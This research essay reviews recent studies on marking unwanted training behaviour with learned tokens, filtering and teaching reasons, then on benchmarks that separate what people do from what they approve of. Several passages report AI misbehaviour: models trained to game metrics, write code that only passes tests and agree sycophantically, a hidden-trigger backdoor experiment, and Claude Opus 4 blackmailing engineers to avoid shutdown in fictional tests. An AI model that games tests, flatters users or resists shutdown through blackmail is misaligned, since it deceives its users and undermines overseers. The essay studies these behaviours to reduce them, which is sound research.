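Marking a behavior in training data often hides it without removing it, and the behavior can return in contexts that resemble the mark. If the mark is an instruction in plain English, a user can easily bring the behavior back by typing something similar. Two recent projects therefore tried marks that have no ordinary meaning.

A model associates nothing with a new token, so the token can't account for anything. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give one a meaning beforehand. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems with a special "quarantine" mode and a new token that signaled it. In the documents, these systems behaved badly in this mode, for the sake of safety research, and behaved well otherwise. The researchers later trained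 the model on thousands of pieces of risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with the token in every prompt.

Without the token in its prompt, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had no such preparation. On other tests of misbehavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. The finished model still carried over harmless features of the advice, such as German or Shakespearean English.

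Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new method on risky advice and about as well on the rest. The new method also didn't work consistently on a smaller model, and using six times as many documents made its results worse. Including the word "quarantine" in an ordinary prompt, without the special token, brought risky advice back to 51%. Even documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking reduced misbehavior somewhat, so part of the benefit didn't come from the documents' safety content.

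The new method had one advantage in reinforcement learning. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models only for giving dangerous advice, the version trained on the widest range of bad behavior stayed well behaved outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When they also rewarded models for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

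Africa and Holmes gave their token its meaning differently, by freezing the model and training only the numbers that represent the new token. They used about a thousand pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The training tasks included naming the trait using the token and picking which of two answers had more of it. They then used the token as the whole inoculation instruction, mixed in unmarked examples of good answers, and deleted the token before release so that no user could type it.

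The table compares this with a version of inoculation prompting that uses an English instruction and also mixes in good answers. All figures are for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and higher is worse. The scales differ between rows, and in the first row the last two columns count misaligned answers to general questions.

| Unwanted behavior | No inoculation | English mark, ordinary use | New token, ordinary use | English mark, user types it | New token, user types the English mark |
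|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a measure of success | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Writing code that only passes the test | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassing replies | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

For the first two behaviors, the new token worked about as well as an English instruction in ordinary use and was much harder to exploit. On dangerous sports advice, typing the English instruction made 32% of answers misaligned in the model trained with that instruction, compared with 0.1% in the model trained with the new token. The second model still had the trait, which returned when the researchers put the deleted token back.

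The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes explain that making a mark impossible to type can't help when the behavior appears without one. They also point out that the English instruction for harassment is a request to be mean, which many models obey anyway.

The way the sycophancy data was built may be part of the problem. In the training conversations, the user is always right, so the model is correct each time it agrees. The data lacks examples in which the user is wrong and the model says so. Marking individual examples does little to fix this, because none of them is faulty on its own. Records of human conduct can have the same gap. If an archive of staff meetings shows everyone agreeing with a manager who happened to be right each time, it contains no meeting that could be marked as one where they should have objected.

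### Marking, filtering or teaching reasons

The obvious alternative to marking bad examples is to delete them. Korbak and colleagues compared the two by removing the worst-scoring documents and training repeatedly on the rest. Filtering was a strong competitor to conditional training and beat it for Python style. But for code and private information, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method they tried, as measured by how far the model's writing departed from that of GPT-3, a much larger model.

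If the filter catches everything, filtering leaves no hidden behavior to bring back, but it also removes whatever else the examples could have taught. Deleting the capitalized Spanish answers to get rid of the Spanish would also remove the examples of capitalization. Similarly, deleting overruled cases from a legal archive would remove the record of what the law used to be.

Another approach keeps the bad examples but stores what the model learns from them in a separate part of the model, which the developer deletes after training. Africa and Holmes compared their token with GRAFT, a method of this kind, on four tasks and three models. GRAFT let through less of the unwanted trait than the token did in 11 of the 12 combinations. But on the sports advice task, the Gemma model kept a harmless feature of the data, remarks on historical background, in only 13% of its answers with GRAFT, compared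 with 89% with the token. Deletion tends to remove both harmful and useful lessons when they come from the same sentences.

A weakness of both marks and filters is that they sort examples without teaching a model why one is better than another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the reasons in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier work at Anthropic, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In a passage quoted by skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, the company reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time in some tests and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

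Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* summarizes the comparison most relevant to marking. Training a model on well-behaved answers cut its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training it on the same answers with the ethical reasoning included cut the rate to 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which an AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas helped as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

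This is good evidence that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do, at least for this kind of misbehavior. A model that has only seen an assistant refuse to read someone's private messages may not respond well to a request to track that person's phone. If it has also learned that the refusal was about privacy, it can apply that reason to the new request.

Reasons are still training text, though, and a model can learn to recite them without acting on them. Someone also has to write them, which is manageable when people agree about what is right and differ only in how well they live up to it. If they disagree about what is right, the writers will supply their own reasons, and the model may learn to apply those more widely and persuasively than it could have applied a bare label.

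### Who assigns the mark

Marks are only as accurate as the judgments behind them. In the work on conditional training, a scoring program made those judgments, and such programs can mark bad text as good or good text as bad. Suppose the forum's scorer misses one insult in ten but marks every civil reply correctly. Of the 100 replies, it will give the good token to 80 civil ones and 2 insults, so a model that starts from the good token will be insulting about 2.4% of the time, which is still much better than 20%.

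The opposite mistake can do damage that is harder to see. Suppose 10 of the 80 civil replies are in a dialect the scorer often misclassifies as rude, and it gives half of them the bad token. That dialect will then make up about 6.5% of what the model writes after the good token, instead of 12.5%. Nobody decided that the dialect was unacceptable, but the model has learned to use it less. A developer who checked the output with the same scorer would not notice the problem.

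A wrong mark can mislead a model more when the marks are nearly always right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often their tags matched the truth. When the tags were no better than chance, the model ignored them and relied on the questions and answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true ones with the distrusted tag, even though the questions and answers it had seen supported the true ones. A few wrong marks in a carefully marked archive could therefore teach a model a false rule that better evidence in the same archive contradicts.

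Inoculation prompting is more tolerant of good examples being marked as bad. Wichers and colleagues put their instructions on clean data and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions in general. A developer who isn't sure which examples are bad can therefore mark all of them with little harm. The instruction can also help the model separate the bad examples from the good ones. Tan and colleagues mixed insecure code that came with a secret trigger phrase into a set of sound code, and gave every example the same instruction, which described an assistant that turns malicious only when an unusual token appears in the prompt. This prevented the trigger from causing broad misbehavior, although the instruction didn't name the trigger or identify the bad examples.

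The developer still has to know what kind of behavior to look for. This is easy enough for code that cheats on a test, but much harder for a norm the developer has never questioned. Africa and Holmes make the stronger assumption that the developer knows which examples to mark.

These experiments marked text for toxicity, reliability, cheating or danger, and the researchers had decided beforehand what counted as bad. None marked whether the people in the text endorsed what they did. The mark for the smoker could come from her own statements about her habit, which would fit Frankfurt's account of endorsement. The mark for a court could come from a later decision, which would fit the official-acts account. The raters and the developer might assign opposite marks to the volunteer at the shelter, just as they might disagree about whose votes to discount as biased.

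Two marks, a good token and a bad token, may also be too few, because people neither endorse nor disown some of their acts, such as half-attentive clicks. Marks can also go out of date. A model trained in 2017 on accurate marks would have been wrong about *Abood* in 2018, when *Janus* overruled it, and would have stayed wrong until somebody changed the mark and retrained the model.

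## Testing whether a model separates what happens from what should

Whatever the training method, someone has to test whether the model learned the difference between what people do and what they approve of. This takes more than one question. Suppose three models have learned about the quiet carriage of a train, where passengers often take calls although most people there disapprove. A tester asks each model whether the next passenger whose phone rings is likely to answer it, and whether that passenger should.

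| Model | Likely to answer? | Should answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always describes the ideal | No | No |
| Always describes what is usual | Yes | Yes |
| Separates the two | Yes | No |

A tester has to ask both questions, because the second alone wouldn't be enough to tell the first model from the third, and the first alone wouldn't be enough to tell the second from the third. The questions also have to be about something where what people do differs from what they approve of. Smoking on the train wouldn't work, because hardly anybody does it and hardly anybody approves of it, so all three models would answer no to both questions.

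### The calibration benchmark

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) built a test from such pairs, the Normative-Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. Its 697 scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications or circumstances, such as two customers whose dining tables never arrived. Candidate A belongs to a group that has historically done better, usually White men, and candidate B to one that has done worse. A language model wrote the scenarios, because real applications never match exactly.

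The descriptive prompt asks what is most likely to happen in the real world, while the normative prompt puts the model in charge and asks what should happen. In the labeling experiment with the four codes, by contrast, both questions were about what was in front of the labeler, and neither asked for a prediction. Another language model then classifies each answer as treating the candidates equally, favoring A or favoring B. A human checker agreed with the classifier on 98.8% of 720 answers, though the checker was one of the researchers.

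The benchmark has three measures:

- Normative Engagement Rate (NER) = share of "should" questions that get an equal answer
- Normative Leakage Rate (NLR) = share of "likely" questions that get an equal answer
- Normative-Descriptive Separation (NDS) = NER − NLR

The table works these out for four invented models.

| Model's habit | NER | NLR | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats candidates equally whatever the question | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
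| Favors A whatever the question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually predicts discrimination but decides equally | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| Rarely predicts a difference but often picks someone | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The criminal justice scenarios show why the second question matters. When Bhargava and colleagues asked six models what sentences two defendants should get, every model gave equal answers at least 98% of the time. When the researchers asked what sentences the defendants were likely to get, the share of equal answers ranged from 4% for GPT-OSS 120B to 100% for GPT-5.5.

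Overall, the two Claude models separated the questions most. The table gives each model's average NDS across the six subjects. The last column covers the 255 scenarios where only one candidate can succeed, including all those on hiring and housing. In those scenarios, the normative prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate, and the researchers later reran it without that instruction.

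| Model | NDS with the instruction | NDS without it | Equal answers where only one can succeed, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 | 41%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 | 22%, 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 | 4%, 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 | 33%, 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 | 50%, 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 | 53%, 100% |

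The scores without the instruction to choose are the better guide. With that instruction, a model could give an equal answer only by disobeying, and the descriptive prompt didn't include it. This difference caused GPT-5.5's negative score. The model never predicted that either job applicant would do better, but it picked one in 44% of the hiring scenarios when told to choose. Without the instruction, it gave nearly the same equal answers to both questions, like the first invented model.

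A score can also be near zero when a model's predictions and decisions often disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions can nearly cancel. Qwen3-32B predicted a difference and then decided equally in 21% of all scenarios, but did the reverse in 15%.

### Are the predictions right?

Bhargava and colleagues did not check the models' predictions against real outcomes. An equal prediction lowers a model's score even when it is correct. In one scenario, two men with clean records, one White and one Black, have pleaded guilty to loitering, and the probation department has recommended the same small fine and community service for both. If judges jailed 8% of White defendants and 12% of Black defendants in such cases, the disparity would be serious, but the most likely sentence for each man would still be the fine. A model would score higher by wrongly predicting jail for the Black defendant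 than by correctly predicting equal sentences.

The problem is smaller in hiring, where even a slight disparity makes one of two applicants more likely to get the job. But the models' highest average scores were in customer service, criminal justice and content moderation, where the prompt asks for each person's most likely outcome, so those scores may partly reflect exaggerated predictions of discrimination. As the researchers acknowledge, models may also predict equal outcomes in some cases because they are cautious about guessing, which doesn't show that they confuse what happens with what should happen.

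### Effects of wording and order

Small changes to the prompts could change how the models ranked. In a simplified version with 20 scenarios per subject, removing the word "should" changed each model's average by less than 0.03, presumably because the prompt still called the model the sole decision maker. Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's average from +0.51 to +0.06 and moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to third. Without "likely", a question about what each candidate gets can be read as a request for a decision. Adding the candidates' names to the full prompts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average from +0.55 to +0.44.

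The order of the candidates had a large effect on the direction of unequal answers but a smaller effect on separation. Bhargava and colleagues scored direction from −1, if all unequal answers favored B, to +1, if all favored A. In the main tests, A always came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in hiring decisions, which looks like a strong preference for the historically privileged candidate. When B came first, it scored −0.91. The average of the two scores is about −0.11, a slight preference for B, while half the difference between them is about 0.80, a very strong preference for whoever came first. All six models favored the first candidate when they had to choose between equals, so an auditor who used only one order would have mistaken this order effect for prejudice.

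### Is equal treatment the right target?

The benchmark counts equal treatment as the right answer to the "should" question, following the part of US discrimination law that forbids treating people differently because of a protected trait. Bhargava and colleagues accept that others would choose differently. A supporter of affirmative action, for example, may think that the candidate from the disadvantaged group should get the job when two candidates are equally qualified.

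The paper argues that NDS is useful on either view because it doesn't depend on which candidate a model favors. But the formula doesn't support this. Suppose a model always predicts that A will get the job and always decides that B should. It separates the two questions perfectly, yet its NER, NLR and NDS are all zero because it never gives an equal answer. Claude Opus 4.6 shows this pattern in the paper's opening example, where it predicts that the White candidate will get an interview and then selects the other one.

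Claude Opus 4.6 reversed direction between the two questions in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, although its preference for the first candidate explains some of these reversals. A score that counted every change of verdict would include all 64, but it would also reward a model that changed its answers at random. A tester therefore needs to say in advance which changes would be right, and this requires a view about what is fair.

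### How alignment affects predictions of human behavior

A base model has learned only to predict text, while an aligned model has had further training on examples and human ratings. If raters reward what they approve of, that training could make a model worse at predicting what people do.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from the same developer. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game with several rounds:

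- bargaining over how to divide a sum of money (1,788 decisions)
- deciding whether to buy from a seller who may lie about quality (3,180)
- negotiating a price (1,182)
- repeated games of cooperation or coordination, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does (3,900)

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to a person's decision. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject", and measured how closely these probabilities tracked the real choices. They dropped a comparison if either model put too little probability on the available options or if both predicted poorly. The base model predicted better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, and the aligned model in the other 22.

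Base models still won about five times as often when both models got identical prompts, so the format of the prompts doesn't explain this. Explicitly asking for a prediction didn't help either. In the bargaining and negotiation games, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do. A developer can't assume that an aligned model will say what people do, rather than what they should do, just because the question is clear.

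Aligned models did better in simpler settings. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. They also won in the first round of the bargaining games, 61 to 32, but from the second round onward the base models won 82 to 4. In the other games, the aligned models' first-round lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment biases predictions toward normative behavior, which helps where people follow norms and hurts where they bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. They connect this to a formula for the best possible result of one common kind of training:

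new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ)

Here τ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behavior. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that people retaliate after 40% of betrayals and cooperate after the other 60%. If cooperation earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliation and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by exp(2), or about 7.4. The model's predicted rate of retaliation falls to about 8%, although people still retaliate 40% of the time.

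The aligned models' success elsewhere is good evidence that training hadn't simply damaged them. The evidence that a pull toward approved conduct caused their failures is weaker, because a low correlation doesn't show which way the predictions erred. "Normative" also refers here both to conduct people approve of and to play that game theory recommends. In the one-shot games, the researchers measured closeness to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aligned models came closer to it, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. But in a single prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters are unlikely to reward as cooperative. Familiarity with textbook games might explain the aligned models' success just as well.

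The comparisons are also not fully independent, because Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235. Still, base models won most comparisons in each of the larger model families. All the models had publicly available weights, and the people were playing against language models, usually without being told.

Even so, researchers who use aligned models to stand in for voters or customers should first compare the models with real people. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when the simulation depends on how people respond to each other over time. For example, simulated neighbors might settle disputes politely that real neighbors would take to court.

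Labeling has a similar problem. Suppose a developer asks an aligned model how common a practice is and whether people approve of it, then looks for cases where the answers differ. If the model underestimates how often people do what raters dislike, it will miss some of those cases. A base model may estimate frequency better, but it won't necessarily judge approval well. The safest source for the descriptive label is a count of what people did, where one exists.

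### Following moral change

What people approve of changes too, so a model that can tell it apart from what people do today may still be wrong about it later. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test whether a learner can keep up with these changes. They collected text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train a small and a large version of Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time, and the experiments used the small ones.

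At each step, a learner sees which answers to moral questions the current century's model prefers, and then updates itself. The researchers describe each model's values by 19 numbers and compare learners with the historical models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions. They set three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
- Predict: match those of later centuries as well.
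- Coevolve: influence the simulated people while learning from them, without holding back their movement toward later values.

One type of learner retrains on each century's preferences, while another extrapolates from them. Suppose one century's model prefers the first of two answers, recorded as −1, and the next century's model prefers the second, recorded as +1. A straight line through these points gives +3 for the following century, so the extrapolating learner trains on the second answer as a strong preference.

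| Task | Full marks | Best score from retraining | Best score from extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Extrapolating made little difference to the best scores, even on the task that rewards prediction. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say their historical models reflect the values of their periods only to a limited extent. The models of different centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions, so a learner that never changed might also have scored well on those questions. The models also started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text.

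The researchers describe their approach as value-neutral because they did not specify which way morality should move. Two of the tasks, however, award more points for resembling later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. That assumption is plausible for the abolition of slavery, but as a general rule it is a value judgment, and a learner trained on it would treat every future change as progress.

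### Better historical models and real surveys

Later projects trained models from scratch on historical text instead of starting from a modern model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before its cutoff date. Historical models of this kind assign increasingly low probability to descriptions of later events, while a modern Llama model does not. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used a larger historical model trained on text from before 1930. They explain that telling a modern model to play someone from the past doesn't reliably remove its information about later events, and they warn that talking to a historical model doesn't establish what people of the period believed.

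A model can imitate old prose well and still misrepresent the norms of the time. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that text GPT-6 writes in the style of a given year usually seems to date from within four years of it. But recent models exaggerate how old writing departs from modern norms, for example by making female characters too pious. A learner that used such text as evidence of past norms would overestimate how much norms have changed.

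Surveys provide a more direct check. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in an earlier and a later year. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test based only on the most common answer would have missed the change.

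The researchers asked six models to predict the full spread of answers for each year. When opinion had shifted between two years, both predictions were closer to the real answers from the same year in 80 to 87% of pairs. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15% of pairs. The models often got the direction of large changes right but underestimated their size. Naming the year in the prompt improved some predictions and worsened about as many. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match less than half the time, so a developer can't assume a model's default answer reflects current opinion.

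Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, also distinguish placing a country correctly now from tracking how its values changed. They examine countries whose values reversed course, since a model could predict many other changes just by assuming that every society is modernizing. According to Saha and colleagues, this study also found that models capture only part of the observed change.

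Other researchers have also studied the concern behind the Coevolve task, that people and AI systems might reinforce each other's outdated views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant gradually learns its user's values and pulls the user back toward its estimate of them. Suppose that circumstances change at a steady rate and that, at each step, the assistant closes 2% of the gap between its estimate and the user's values, while the user moves 10% of the way toward that estimate. The equations imply that the user's values then lag six times as far behind circumstances as they would without the assistant. Updating the assistant faster reduces the lag.

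*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models shared factual beliefs and finds a threshold in the level of mutual trust between people and AI. Below the threshold, the group's belief converges on the truth, but slightly above it, every simulation settled on a false belief. Neither model measures how much real assistants influence their users.

### Separating the questions is not enough

A model can give different answers about what happens and what should happen, yet still recommend a norm that few people endorse. In the loitering scenario, the maximum penalty is 30 days in jail. Suppose a model predicts a fine for the White defendant and jail for the Black defendant, then recommends the full 30 days for both. The benchmark would count this as successful separation because it compares the two recommended sentences only with each other, even though few people would think either man deserved a month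 in jail.

Matching a period's values has the same weakness. A learner tested on following the 18th century gets full marks for reproducing that century's values, including any approval of slavery. A correct answer to a question about norms also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In NormGym, the agents' stated beliefs improved, but they kept breaking the norm.

To find out whether anyone endorses a model's answers, a tester has to compare them with evidence from outside the test. For the loitering case, that could be the sentences the law allows, or those that defendants, shopkeepers and other residents could all accept. These standards might support different sentences, and the model's ability to tell "likely" from "should" gives no reason to prefer either standard.
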